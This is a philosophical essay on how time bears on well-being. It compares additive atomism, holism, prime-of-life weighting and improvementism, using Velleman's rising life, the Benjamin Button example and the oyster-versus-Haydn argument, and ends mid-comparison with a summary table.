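# Momentary and lifetime well-being: how time enters into a good life

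## Well-being at a moment and over a whole life

A person's well-being is how well things go for her. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in. They also disagree about whether a good life is just a life with a lot of good in it, or whether the order in which good and bad came, and how one led to the other, also matter. Recent discussion of time and well-being usually starts from a pair of imaginary lives that the philosopher David Velleman described in *Well-Being and Time* (1991).

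Velleman asks his reader to imagine two lives that contain the same total well-being. One begins in deprivation, continues through a troubled youth and setbacks in early adulthood, and improves only in middle age, with success and then a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and some early triumphs, runs into disasters in midlife and ends in misery. Each moment in one life matches a moment of equal worth in the other, so the retirement in the first life is exactly as good as the childhood in the second.

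Velleman expects most people to think the rising life is the better one to have lived. He offers this as a guess, without survey evidence, but his argument requires only that a sensible person could hold such a preference. Preferring a life of great joys and sorrows to one of steady contentment, with equal total well-being, would support his argument just as well, because if a life's value were simply the sum of its moments, there could be no reason to prefer either.

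The preference for the rising life over the falling one is puzzling because both contain the same total good. Anyone who holds it has to say that rearranging the goods within a person's life can benefit her without giving her any more of them. Velleman answers that people have two kinds of interests, one in being well off at each moment and one in having a good life. A rearrangement can serve a person's interest in having a good life without changing the total of her good moments.

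Velleman doubts that people fail to accept the stipulation because they assume, without noticing, that misery in old age is worse than misery in childhood, or that adults get more out of success than children get out of play. He thinks that people asked for a reason would say that a life that gets better is better, other things being equal, and would not mention the intensity of old people's sorrows. This is a rather weak defence, since the reasons people give are not always the ones that moved them. Philosophers who take the preference at face value disagree about its source. Some credit the improvement itself, and others credit the story that connects the early hardship with the later success.

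### What well-being is, and when a person has it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Well-Being* defines the term as what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful to her for getting something else. Being good for someone is different from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer is a good quality in the painting, but it is not good for the painting. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but whether it was good for the giver is a separate question. Similarly, when Velleman calls the rising life better, he means that it was better for the person who lived it, not that it makes a better story or that she deserves more admiration. Well-being can also be negative. A person in unending agony has a life that is worse for her than no life at all.

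Theories of well-being are usually divided into three families. Hedonism holds that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theories hold that a person fares well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person, and not just because she enjoys or wants them. These theories differ in how easily they allow us to date a benefit. A pleasure occurs when someone feels it, but the benefit of satisfying a desire is harder to date, since a woman may want something at twenty and get it at sixty, long after she stopped caring.

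People assess well-being on three scales of time. Momentary well-being is how well off a person is at a particular time. One can also ask how well she fared over a period, as people do when they call their twenties the best years of their lives. Lifetime well-being is how good the whole life is for the person who lives it. Ordinary English does not treat the scales quite alike. As Velleman points out, people readily speak of a good life but seldom of a good moment, and they tend to keep the word "well-being" for how someone is doing just now. He counts all of these as judgments of what is good for the person. (One dissenter, Ben Bramble, in his *Précis of The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, thinks that only whole lives have well-being and that remarks about good days and good decades are at best metaphorically true; Ben Bradley, in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, objects to any view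 on which talk of a life that starts badly and gets better comes out as nonsense.)

On the additive view, lifetime well-being is the sum of momentary well-being, so a good day is just a day on which one is mostly well off, and a good life is a string of good years. Velleman rejects this view. He thinks a person's lifetime well-being might equal the sum in a particular case, but that this would ordinarily be an accident. He allows an exception for a life with almost no structure, such as that of someone kept semiconscious and inactive from birth to death, whose value would equal the sum of its moments.

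He also thinks that some creatures have well-being only at particular moments. He assumes that a cow cannot conceive of itself as lasting through time, so it cannot care which sequence of good and bad moments it gets. He concludes that a cow's good moments do not add up to anything, and that there is no such thing as how well its life as a whole went for it. This conclusion depends on a principle many would dispute, that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that is incapable of caring about it.

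### Five stages, fifty-two units

Velleman's two lives are hard to compare because they differ in much besides order. A child cannot write a great novel or enjoy a long marriage, so it takes some effort to imagine a childhood as good as the best retirement. Hersch and Weltman (2025), in *It's Not the Slope that Matters*, avoid this problem by using Benjamin Button, the F. Scott Fitzgerald character who is born old and grows younger until he dies an infant. They imagine two Buttons who do the same things at the same biological ages. Forwards Button lives in the usual order. Backwards Button starts by pottering about in old age, then runs his business, goes to university, and ends in the nursery. Each gets 2 units of well-being from infancy, 5 from childhood, 10 from young adulthood, 15 from middle age and 20 from old age, for a total of 52.

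| Stage lived | Forwards Button | Total so far | Backwards Button | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 15 | 35 |
| 3 | 10 | 17 | 10 | 45 |
| 4 | 15 | 32 | 5 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 | 52 | 2 | 52 |

The two lives reach the same total only at the end. If both Buttons died after three stages, Backwards Button would have had 45 units and Forwards Button 17, and hardly anyone would prefer Forwards Button's life for its upward slope. The puzzle is therefore about complete lives of equal length.

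Reversing a life may change more than the order of its good and bad periods. Hersch and Weltman imagine Backwards Button as an actor who starts life in old age, when he gives his finest performances, and who by childhood finds acting frustrating and rarely does it. A critic can object that nobody works towards a triumph that comes first, so it may be worth less to him than it would be at the end of a normal career. They reply by changing the example to a life of religious contemplation, or of teaching, where little depends on building up to anything. That seems to work for those lives, but the critic can still say that many actual lives are more like the actor's. Hersch and Weltman accept that if their case for treating the Buttons as equals fails, the stipulation of equal well-being is implausible too. They think the lives are equally good, and that people who favour the upward slope are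 responding to something that often comes with it, such as having good things still ahead.

Units of well-being are an idealisation, because they presuppose a single scale that can measure both a year of study and a year with grandchildren. A hedonist may accept such a scale, at least in principle. But as Raibley notes in *Atomism and Holism in the Theory of Personal Well-being* (2015), precise and comparable figures are very hard to get if well-being includes knowledge and achievement as well as pleasure.

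### Atomism and the ways of denying it

Raibley's essay also supplies the vocabulary in which philosophers now usually put the dispute. Atomism about well-being, as he describes it, combines three claims.

1. Moments come first. Momentary well-being is more basic than well-being over any longer stretch, and does not derive from facts about the life as a whole.
2. A moment's value depends only on that moment. Events at other times may cause a person to be happy or wretched now, but they cannot otherwise make her better or worse off now.
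3. Order is irrelevant. The value of a period or a life is a simple function of the values of its moments, and the function takes no account of their sequence.

Adding is the most popular such function, but averaging would also work. Each Button averages 10.4 per stage, so they tie again. Atomism doesn't specify what makes a moment good. For this reason, in an earlier paper, *A New Well-Being Atomism* (2022), Hersch and Weltman call it a meta-theory, a theory about what the true theories of well-being have in common. Atomism's best-known defenders, Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, are hedonists, and pleasure suits atomism well because a pleasure seems to be wholly present when one feels it.

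Anyone who denies at least one of the three claims is a holist, but holist views differ considerably depending on which claim they deny. One kind of holist denies only that order is irrelevant. On this view, the stages of both Buttons' lives are still worth 2, 5, 10, 15 and 20, which add up to 52, but lifetime well-being is no longer the sum. Forwards Button's life may be worth more than 52 to him, or Backwards Button's less. Guy Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, calls this non-neutralist holism.

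Suppose instead that the holist keeps the irrelevance of order and denies that a moment's value depends only on that moment. Forwards Button's old age might be worth 20 considered by itself and 23 once we take into account that it was the culmination of decades of effort. His life now adds up to 55. Fletcher calls this view moment-externalist holism and attributes it to Dale Dorsey and Antti Kauppinen, among others. So a holist can add up the values of moments, provided she lets those values depend on the rest of the life. The view faces two difficulties. If later events count as well as earlier ones, how well off someone was at thirty may remain unsettled until she is seventy, which many find hard to believe. And James Brown points out in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life* (2019) that the original puzzle no longer arises. If Forwards Button's life sums to 55 and Backwards Button's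 to 52, the two lives no longer have equal totals, and we need no special theory to explain why anyone would prefer the one with the larger total.

A more thorough holist denies that momentary well-being is more basic than lifetime well-being. She starts with the value of the whole life and assigns each stage whatever it contributed to that value. These contributions may still add up to the value of the whole, and their order need not matter when they are added, because it has already helped determine that value. Raibley attributes a view of this sort to Kauppinen. He also mentions a more radical possibility, that momentary and lifetime well-being are unrelated, so that someone could fare well at every moment of a life that went badly overall.

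Raibley reads Velleman as denying that momentary well-being is prior to lifetime well-being, while Fletcher reads him as accepting it. Everyone agrees that, for Velleman, a moment's value does not depend on what happens later, so later success does not make a miserable child better off at the time. They also agree that he denies that a life's value is a simple function of the value of its moments. The disagreement seems to be over what priority means. Velleman holds that a life's value does not come from its moments alone, and that a moment's value is not a share of the life's value. He can accept the priority of moments if it means only that they do not get their value from the whole life, but not if it means that their value is more basic than the life's.

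### Two questions

Two questions recur throughout the subject. The first is how the parts of a life make up its value. The second arises for a person still in the middle of her life, who has to decide how much weight to give herself at other times, such as the old woman she will become, whose desires may be different, and the girl whose ambitions she has dropped.

Someone on Forwards Button's path who has reached young adulthood could gain 4 units now by giving up 5 in old age. If she did, her life would run 2, 5, 14, 15, 15 and total 51. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that one should not prefer a smaller present good to a greater future one, and on his principle she should refuse. The additive view alone does not imply this, because she could agree that a life's value is the sum of its moments and still care more about this year than about a year four decades off. The question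 is then whether she is making a mistake.

The two questions bear on each other. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, says that the appeal of upward-sloping lives seems to challenge traditional principles about what is rational as well as what is good. Velleman takes prudence to be concern for the value of one's whole life, so it may sometimes be prudent to take a lesser, nearer good if that makes the life better. On his view, the young woman could be right to settle for 51.

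## Adding up the moments

The additive view is easy to write as a formula. Let w(t) stand for how well off a person is at time t, and let W stand for the value of her whole life. Then

W = w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n)

where n is the number of moments she lives through. If we treat each stage of life as one moment, W is 52 for both Buttons. On a graph with time along the bottom and momentary well-being up the side, W is the area under the curve, as Hersch and Weltman put it in *A New Well-Being Atomism*.

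The formula needs a common unit, so that one more unit in infancy adds as much to a life as one more unit in old age. It also needs a zero point, a level at which a time is neither good nor bad for the person living through it. The position of the zero makes no difference when we compare complete lives of equal length. If we had set it wrong and each stage was really worth 2 units less than we thought, the Buttons would have 42 units each and still tie. But suppose Forwards Button lives through a sixth stage that we had valued at 1 unit. His total would rise from 52 to 53 on the old scale, but fall from 42 to 41 on the corrected one, where the extra stage is worth −1. We therefore have to settle where zero lies before we can use the formula to tell whether a longer life is better.

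Hersch and Weltman leave open how long a moment is. An instant with no duration seems too short, since it takes a little time to enjoy anything. Richard Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, points out that people listening to music bring to each brief moment their memory of what came before and their anticipation of what is coming. Moments can also be too long. Our example counts all of old age as one moment, which hides whether its good years came first or last. If a moment could be as long as a life, the additive view would be trivially true. The additive theorist needs moments long enough for something good to happen in them but short enough that the order of events inside them doesn't matter, and it isn't obvious that any one length meets both conditions.

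### Summing and averaging

An atomist could also average the moments by dividing W by n. Both methods compare the Buttons in the same way, but they can rank lives of different lengths differently. On the original scale, Forwards Button's sixth stage is like a mildly good year at the end of a very good life. It raises his total to 53 and lowers his average to 8.8. If the average measured how good his life was for him, it would have been better for him to die at the end of the fifth stage, even though he enjoyed the sixth.

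Backwards Button's case is worse for the averaging view. His best stage comes first, so his average runs 20, 17.5, 15, 12.5 and 10.4, and the view implies that every stage after the first makes his life worse, although every stage is good. It also implies that a bad stage can improve a bad life. If someone has lived through two stages worth −10 each, a third worth −5 raises her average from −10 to about −8.3. These results give an atomist a strong reason to sum the values of the stages rather than average them.

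Summing also has the advantage of simplicity, because there are no weights to defend. Anyone who thinks that some years count for more has to say which ones, and by how much. The philosopher Michael Slote thinks that what happens in the prime of life counts for most, and that the successes of childhood and old age count for little or nothing in the life as a whole. Hersch and Weltman reply that an atomist can get nearly the same result by saying that catching a frog or winning at bingo has a small value, which goes into the sum like any other. They add that people who think a bad childhood doesn't make a life worse at all have to explain why parents go to such lengths to provide good ones. (Parents have the child's future in mind too, of course, so this isn't decisive.)

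Adding up moments suits hedonism particularly well, because one could in principle total pleasures and pains. An early pleasure may affect later ones, for instance through memory, but the values of the later moments already include those effects, and hedonists count nothing besides pleasure and pain.

Another attraction of the sum is that, unlike a discounted sum, it gives every moment of a life equal weight. Kraut defends this equality in *Well-Being and Time*, a chapter with the same title as Velleman's essay. He holds that we should assess a whole life by adding the good and subtracting the bad, and that no period inherently has less value for the person than any other. Equal weight doesn't settle the choice between summing and averaging, though, since an average also weights all moments equally.

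### The oyster and Haydn

In *The Nature of Existence* (1927), the British idealist J. M. E. McTaggart compared a human life of a million years, full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure, with an "oyster-like" life that has very little consciousness and only a very slight excess of pleasure over pain. He thought that the oyster-like life would be better if it went on long enough, and eventually a million times better. Summing the moments leads to this conclusion, which most people find very hard to accept.

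Roger Crisp, in *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), illustrates the argument with a choice between two lives. An angel offers you either the life of the composer Haydn, who will write wonderful music, enjoy success and honour, and die at seventy-seven, or the life of an oyster, which feels only a mild pleasure, something like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

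Suppose that Haydn's life is worth 52 units and that the oyster gains a thousandth of a unit each year. After 52,000 years, the oyster's life is worth as much as Haydn's, and after 52 billion years it is worth a million times more. Different figures would change only how long this takes. If Haydn's life were worth a thousand times more, the oyster would need to live a thousand times longer to match it.

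Kraut, who rejects McTaggart's conclusion, considers several explanations of why it is wrong. One is that an oyster's pleasures may never add up to anything because it has no idea of itself as lasting from one day to the next. Velleman thinks the same about cows. But this explanation does not apply to a person who lives a long, dull life and knows that she has been in the bath for 60,000 years. Her pleasures would still add up to more than Haydn's.

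Alternatively, the pleasure might stop being good for the oyster after a while, or each year of it might add less than the year before. If the first year is worth a thousandth of a unit and each later year is worth 1 per cent less than the last, the oyster's total never goes above a tenth of a unit, however long it lives. Haydn's life therefore remains better than the oyster's. But this view gives up equal concern for every part of a life, because two years that feel exactly alike differ in value if one comes later. It also gives up atomism, because a year's value depends on how many years came before it.

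Kraut favours the explanation that goods belong to different orders. A sufficient amount of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one, and there is no common measure for working out how much of the lower good would make up for a loss of the higher. He compares a student who writes many C papers with one who writes fewer A papers. The first is the inferior student, however many papers he writes. Kraut thinks the superiority of higher goods needs no explanation, because we have experienced both kinds of good and our experience makes the judgment self-evident.

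If Kraut is right, the additive formula holds only within each order, and a life needs two totals instead of one. His analogy does little to support this. We judge how good a student is by the quality of the work, which is closer to averaging than to adding, whereas Kraut thinks that the goods of a life do add up. Another difficulty arises from a long series of lives between Haydn's and the oyster's, each very slightly duller than the last and a thousand times longer. At each step, the extra length seems worth the slight loss. Unless each life could be better than the one before without the last being better than the first, Kraut has to find a step at which a tiny loss of quality outweighs any gain in length, and it is hard to see where that step would be.

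Jeff McMahan, in a review of Kraut's *The Quality of Life* (2018), agrees that no amount of basking in the sun could be better than a sufficient amount of the best music. But he doubts that simple pleasures are immeasurably lower, as Kraut claims, because basking is sometimes preferable to listening to great music. Kraut thinks that a person facing a future of only oyster-like pleasures has good reason to hope to die first. McMahan responds with the example of an unreflective castaway who spends his days bathing, lying in the sun and eating coconuts. The castaway's well-being would be low, but his life could still be worth living.

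Hersch and Weltman, replying to Owen King's objection that on the additive view a long enough life barely worth living beats a shorter excellent one, suggest two ways an atomist can resist the argument. One is to adjust the numbers, so that moments of an excellent life are worth orders of magnitude more than moments of a dull one. This fails against Crisp's angel, who will lengthen the oyster's life by as many orders of magnitude as it takes. The other is to blame the theory of what is good. An objective-list theorist can say that a nearly miserable life contains few or none of the things on the list. If it contains none, the oyster's life scores zero however long it lasts. The sum then gives the right answer about Haydn, but only if mild pleasure has no value at all, which the castaway makes difficult to believe. So the argument remains a serious problem for additive hedonists, and for anyone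 else who counts mild pleasure as a small good. Averaging avoids the problem, but it has the implication about a mildly good year that I described earlier.

### Happiness in the bank

Velleman objects in *Well-Being and Time* that, on the additive view, a happy childhood would be so much well-being "in the bank". Every good year would raise the lowest value the life could end up with, and every bad year would lower the highest. He says people don't read biographies this way. After the first few chapters they think they know how well the subject's first fifteen years went, but they don't treat those years as an amount already added to the value of his whole life. Giving childhood a smaller weight wouldn't meet the objection, because a happy childhood would still put well-being in the bank, only less of it.

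How much the credit from early happiness guarantees depends on how bad later life can be. After two stages Backwards Button has 35 units and Forwards Button has 7. If no stage can be worse than −20 and the other three go as badly as possible, Backwards Button ends with −25 and Forwards Button with −53. A happy start therefore doesn't guarantee a good life, only a better one overall than a less happy start followed by the same misfortunes.

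An additive theorist can accept that much. Readers of a biography know that most of the story is still to come, which may be enough to explain why they regard the outcome as open. If the subject had died at fifteen, it would matter a good deal that his fifteen years were happy. Velleman goes further and claims that some turns of events may be so bad for a life that no amount of earlier happiness could offset them. An additive theorist must deny this, but the claim needs a separate defence, which the comparison with a bank doesn't provide.

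### Egg rolls and plum sauce

Velleman also has a more theoretical argument, based on the fact that values often fail to add. Two egg rolls are worth less than twice as much as one, and an egg roll with plum sauce is worth more than the egg roll and the sauce separately. If one egg roll is worth 5 and two are worth 7, we can say that the second has a marginal value of 2. The two values then add up to 7, but only because we got the 2 by subtracting 5 from the total.

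One might reply that this holds for food but not for well-being itself. A second egg roll may do a person less good than the first, but a second helping of good is surely as good as the first. Velleman answers that we measure each helping in a separate context. When we judge someone's financial well-being we ignore her emotional state, and when we judge her emotional well-being we ignore her bank balance. Money may do less for her if she is depressed, and we miss that in both judgments, so we can't add the two to get her overall well-being. In the same way, he thinks, when we judge how well off she is at one moment, we leave out how the value of that moment interacts with the value of earlier and later ones.

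He compares adding the values of moments to multiplying probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of two traits gives the probability of having both only if the traits are independent. If red hair and a hot temper tend to go together, someone with both is less unusual than multiplying would suggest. Adding the values of moments similarly assumes that those values are independent.

Velleman's argument shows that additivity is an assumption, but not that it is false. We know that money and mood interact because we can describe how. Many interactions between moments are causal, and the value of the later moment already includes their effects. For example, an early success can make later work more enjoyable. Velleman needs an interaction that remains after we count these. The obvious candidates are the ones he started with, such as effort that later success rewards, so his theoretical argument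 seems to depend on the same judgments about lives he wanted it to explain.

### Richer moments

Hersch and Weltman agree that a person's past can affect how much an event is worth to her, but they count this effect as part of her well-being at the later moment. On their account, momentary well-being has three components. The discrete component is the good she enjoys at that moment, taken by itself. The retrospective component is the value the moment has in light of her past, and the expectational component is the value it has in light of what she expects, or could reasonably expect. W is then the sum of momentary well-being, with all three components included.

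Hersch and Weltman give the example of a scientist who wins a Nobel Prize. She might feel only anxiety beforehand, be numb with surprise on the day, and be too modest to gloat afterwards. If we count only how she feels, the prize hardly improves her life. But from the day she wins it, she is someone whose years of hard work led to a Nobel Prize, and Hersch and Weltman can count this as good for her even if she never thinks about it. A hedonist who rejects such goods can still use their account by setting the other two components to zero.

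The account can also accommodate McMahan's judgment that contented dementia can be bad for someone who was once a rational, autonomous person, even if her simple pleasures are just like those of a flourishing infant. An atomist who agrees can give her a low retrospective component because of what she used to be.

This may no longer be atomism, which requires that a moment's value depend only on that moment. Hersch and Weltman say that it is, because it is a fact about the scientist now that she worked hard. They compare her to someone who judges today that the painting in front of her is better than one she saw yesterday. They say that what matters is that the comparison is possible in the present, and that anything else that made it possible would do just as well. This last claim is hard to accept, because a false memory of hard work might make the same comparison possible, and most people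 who value earned success would not think that it did just as well. If the hard work has to be real, the value of the moment does seem to depend on another time.

Hersch and Weltman count what a person could expect of the future toward well-being, but not what actually happens. In their example, a physicist named Albert dies a year before finishing his life's research, having trained a student who can complete it. On their view, his life is better because he could expect her to succeed, and it is no worse if a freak accident then stops her from finishing the work. They admit that this leaves out part of what many people believe about such cases. They compare his effort to a sound investment, whose price depends on what one could expect of it, not on how it turned out.

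### Whether everyone's life adds up in the same way

Everyone in the dispute so far assumes that there is one correct way to combine the moments of a life. Christopher Frugé, in *Aggregating Personal Value*, lists some alternatives to adding them up. Nietzsche suggests in one passage that a life is as good as its highest point, which would make each Button's life worth 20. Larry Temkin thinks it is sometimes better to spread bad things over a long time and to concentrate good ones, and John Broome suggests that evenness may be important. Frugé himself proposes that the correct method depends on the person. Her goods and bads combine in a certain way because she values their combining in that way. If two people live through the same five stages, one might have a life worth 52 while the other, who cares about steady improvement, has a better one.

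Frugé starts with a cup of coffee that tastes good, which is worth +7, but burns your tongue, which is worth −5. Together they are worth +2, but neither your liking the taste nor your disliking the pain, taken separately, makes one cancel part of the other. He concludes that you must also have some attitude to the two taken together. This seems too quick, because if we put the taste and the burn on one scale, with good above zero and bad below it, we have already settled that they offset each other. Frugé could reply that the common scale is what needs explaining, but it isn't clear that an attitude to the combination would explain the scale better than the scale would explain the attitude.

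His argument from alienation is stronger. Many philosophers think that nothing can be good for a person if it doesn't appeal to her at all. Frugé extends this to total lifetime well-being. If someone cares most about her life continually getting better, it would be odd to tell her that her lifetime good is just the sum of her well-being at each moment.

An additive theorist can respond by counting the fulfilment of this wish as one more good and adding it to the rest. Frugé replies with a puzzle. Suppose someone values an even life and has had a perfectly even one. If she now gets 2 extra units for having the life she values, her life is no longer even, so she loses the 2 units, and then it is even again. The puzzle doesn't arise if evenness affects only how her moments combine. An additive theorist could avoid it by giving her the 2 units for evenness among her other goods only, but that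 restriction needs some justification.

Frugé's view has awkward results for those who have no attitude to their lives as a whole. He thinks his cat probably has one, since it will wait for his scraps instead of eating its dry food now, so its good adds up in the simple way. A beetle may have good moments that never add up to anything. A lobster may not even combine the pains it feels in different parts of its body at the same time. Human infants may start out in the same position, although their early years count towards the whole once they develop the right attitudes. If an infant dies before then, its good and bad days never amount to a good or bad life, and we can say only what its life would have been like. Frugé considers avoiding these results by letting goods simply add up unless a person cares about some other method, but he rejects the idea as ad hoc. Many readers will think a little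 untidiness is worth accepting if it lets us say that a child who lived happily for a year had a good, short life.

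## Whether an improving life is better because it improves

If Velleman is right about what people would say, most of those who prefer an improving life prefer it because it improves. Several philosophers agree that timing matters in itself, but they disagree about which times matter and why.

### The prime of life

Slote argues in his essay *Goods and Lives* (1982) that the prime of life counts for most. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, which criticises the essay, quotes him as saying that we have "a definite tendency to discount youthful misfortune or success". The course notes *MODULE 3* (2025) list some of his arguments, including one about dreams. A dream may be delightful or horrible while it lasts, but we hardly count it when we ask how someone's life went. So one part of a life can matter less than another simply because of the kind of part it is.

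Slote's claim is about childhood itself, so he can accept that childhood affects what comes later. If a wretched childhood ruins someone's middle age, Slote can count the ruined middle age in full.

Suppose, for illustration, that the prime-of-life view counts the good in infancy, childhood and old age at half its value. Forwards Button's life is then worth 1 + 2.5 + 10 + 15 + 10, or 38.5. Backwards Button's life is worth the same because, as Fletcher notes, Slote identifies the prime of life with biological maturity, and both Buttons get the same amount of good at each biological age. We could instead give full weight to the third and fourth stages in the order lived, which would leave Backwards Button with 33.5, but then his childhood would get more weight than his middle age, the opposite of what Slote had in mind. The prime-of-life view can therefore favour a rising life only when more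 of its good happens to fall in the prime.

Piper doubts that timing itself matters even there. In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter of the same book, she suggests that we take mature achievements more seriously because they come from fully developed physical and mental capacities. If human beings matured between the ages of two and five, we might care most about what they did at that age. This fits Hersch and Weltman's reply that catching a frog has a small value. We have arguably already allowed for this difference by setting middle age at 15 and childhood at 5, so halving the 5 would count it twice.

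Slote also claims that what happens late in life carries more weight. He bases this on a comparison of two politicians. One spends his early career out of power, wins office late, does a great deal of good and dies at a decent age, still in office. The other wins the same office in his youth and also does much good, but soon loses it and never regains it. Slote thinks we naturally regard the first man as the more fortunate. Giving later life more weight is in tension with discounting old age, although he could say that the weights rise until a person's powers begin to fail, and the first politician still has all his powers when he dies.

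In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman agrees with Slote about the politicians but not about the explanation. Suppose a man knows nothing about his own life, not even his age, and can choose to have ten years of political success in either his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects that the man wouldn't mind which, and that he might reasonably prefer to have them while young. He would start to care only if told that the early success came before a collapse and the late success after a long climb.

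In *The Trajectory of a Life*, Cahn and Vitrano argue that people who prefer late success underrate the advantages of early success. They describe a philosopher who publishes a famous book within ten years of her doctorate and never writes anything as good again. She still gets a post at a prestigious university and invitations to lecture, and remains celebrated as the book's author. Her early success keeps benefiting her, so the example doesn't settle how to compare two lives with equal totals. But Slote asks for our reaction to the politicians "without hearing anything more", and we may be overlooking how the second man benefited from having been in office at thirty.

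### Gains and losses as goods in themselves

Improvementism is the view that a gain in momentary well-being is good in itself and a loss bad in itself, in addition to the value of the levels reached. Stephen Campbell, in *When the Shape of a Life Matters* (2015), lists Amartya Sen and Larry Temkin among those who entertain or endorse the idea that shape itself matters, but its main defenders are Joshua Glasgow and Frances Kamm. On Glasgow's account, if someone has 5 units of well-being on Tuesday and 10 on Wednesday, her life has improved by more than the extra 5, because it now also contains a gain. Kamm thinks it is bad to get less good from each additional moment than one has had so far. Velleman thinks a rise matters because of the story behind it, but Kamm thinks a rise is better than a fall even when the good times do nothing to redeem the bad ones.

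Suppose that each unit gained adds g to the value of a life, and each unit lost subtracts g. Forwards Button gains 3, 5, 5 and 5 between stages, a total of 18. His life is worth 52 + 18g, and Backwards Button's is worth 52 − 18g. If g is one half, the totals are 61 and 43.

We don't need to look at each step to work this out. Every intermediate level enters the calculation twice, once as the end of one change and once as the start of the next, so it cancels:

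W = w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n) + g[w(n) − w(1)]

If gains and losses count equally, the bonus depends only on the difference between the first stage and the last. A life that runs 2, 15, 5, 10, 20 then gets the same bonus as Forwards Button's, which runs 2, 5, 10, 15, 20, despite the crash in the middle. This is an odd result for anyone who admired the rising life for its steady progress. An improvementist can avoid it by counting losses more heavily than gains. If each unit of loss subtracts 1 and each unit of gain adds one half, the life with the crash is worth 56, while Forwards Button's is still worth 61.

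If gains and losses count equally, we can also write the formula like this:

W = (1 − g)w(1) + w(2) + … + w(n − 1) + (1 + g)w(n)

In its simplest form, improvementism gives extra weight to the last stage of a life and takes the same amount from the first. So it is a view about how a life begins and ends, and has little to do with slope.

### Making the beginning worse

A life can improve over time because its later years are good or because its early years were bad. Fletcher bases an objection on this. In his example, you are near the end of a life whose second half has been very successful, but an accident in middle age wiped out your memory of the first half. You pay someone to find out what it was like. He phones with the "good news" that your early life was horrible, which means your life has improved. Fletcher thinks you had no reason to hope for this, and he points out that people with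 happy childhoods don't regret them for making their lives improve less.

Fletcher's other examples involve a choice. In one, a parent expects her child's adulthood to go fairly well, and moves from Nice Town to Underwhelming Town so that the child will have a slightly worse start and therefore a rising life. The effects of the move will disappear by adulthood. Because we might object only to interfering with someone else's life, he also imagines a person who does this to himself, leaving parties early and choosing slightly less enjoyable books in the first half of his life. If an uphill shape contributes to lifetime well-being, there is some reason to do these things. Fletcher thinks there is no such reason, and concludes that the shape doesn't contribute.

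Glasgow replies to objections of this kind by suggesting that the value of a sequence's shape is always less than the difference in momentary value between its first and last moments. In our formula, the shape of Forwards Button's life is worth 18g and the difference is 18, so his principle implies that g is less than 1. Lowering the first stage by one unit then removes a unit of well-being and adds only g to the value of the shape, so the parent who moves always does her child more harm than good. If g were 1.5, Forwards Button would be better off with a joyless infancy. His life would be worth 79 with an infancy worth 2, and 80 with an infancy worth 0.

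Fletcher calls the reply coherent but ad hoc. He thinks that, to rule out every case of this kind, even a fractional loss of well-being must outweigh the value of the shape, and he finds it a striking coincidence that the shape's value should always be the one outweighed. Hersch and Weltman, in *It’s Not the Slope that Matters*, similarly complain that overall well-being seems to provide the whole explanation.

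The charge is too strong as stated. When the first stage is lowered, the loss of well-being and the benefit to the shape grow in proportion, so the loss is larger at any g below 1, and no coincidence is needed. The shape can still matter a great deal, enough to outweigh a lower total. At a g of one half, a life that runs 2, 5, 10, 10, 20 adds up to only 47 but has a value of 56, so it is better than a flat life of 10.4 in every stage, which has a total and a value of 52.

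A more serious problem is that the reply depends on how long a moment is. If we divide each stage into ten equal moments, Forwards Button's infancy becomes ten moments worth 0.2 each, and his old age ten moments worth 2 each. The sum is still 52, but the difference between the first moment and the last is now 1.8. If g has to be below 1, his whole rise is worth less than 1.8 units. If we divide each stage into a thousand moments, it is worth less than 0.018. With the ten-moment division, we could keep the rise worth 9 units, as it was when g was one half, by setting g at 5. But then every tenth of a unit taken from a baby's first moment would add half a unit to the value of its life's shape. Either the shape hardly matters or there is a strong reason to give babies a terrible start. Fletcher's suspicion that an uphill shape can only be a tie-breaker looks right after all, at least for this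 version of the view.

An improvementist might do better to compare each stage with every earlier one, rather than only with its neighbour. Hersch and Weltman describe Glasgow's account in roughly this way, as adding value for every pair of moments between which well-being rises. The five stages make ten pairs, and Forwards Button's gains across them add up to 92. If each unit of gain is worth an eighth of a unit, his life is worth 63.5 and Backwards Button's 40.5. This is the same as giving the five stages weights of 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5. We can get similar weights however finely we divide a life, as long as we reduce the rate as the number of pairs grows, so the problem about the length of moments disappears. But this returns us to Slote's claim that later goods count for more, and Velleman's politician, who doesn't mind whether he succeeds in his thirties or his fifties, is an objection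 to that claim.

Both versions also imply that a bad childhood has some compensation. At a g of one half, the child in Underwhelming Town gets back half of what it loses by moving, whereas Fletcher thinks it gets back nothing. Some people might take a little comfort from the phone call, but it is hard to tell whether they would be pleased about the slope or just relieved that the horrible part was over.

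Dorsey has a different objection to improvementism. If a life is better because it improves, he argues, a weekend should be too, and this seems wrong to him. Glasgow accepts something close to this implication, since he thinks an uphill year can be preferable to a downhill one. Dorsey also imagines two people who spend their lives connected to a computer that gives them bare sensory pleasure. One person's pleasure increases slightly twice a year and the other's decreases, but the totals are the same. Dorsey can't see how it could matter when the pleasure comes. The example counts against improvementism because only the direction of change could make one life better than the other.

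### Endings that count for more

Fletcher proposes a view he calls End of Life, on which a person's momentary well-being at the end of her life contributes more to her lifetime well-being than her momentary well-being at any other point. In the usual examples, the life that improves is also the one that ends well, so these examples support this view as much as they support improvementism.

In our example, if old age came last and counted one and a half times, Forwards Button's life would be worth 62. Backwards Button ends with his infancy, so his life would be worth 53. The table compares this view with the others, using the same illustrative weights as before. In the last column, Forwards Button has an extra stage of feeble old age worth 1 unit.

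| View | Forwards Button | Backwards Button | Forwards Button with a sixth stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sum | 52 | 52 | 53 |
| Prime of life, other stages at half weight | 38.5 | 38.5 | 39 |
| Improvementism, g = 0.5 | 61 | 43 | 52.5 |
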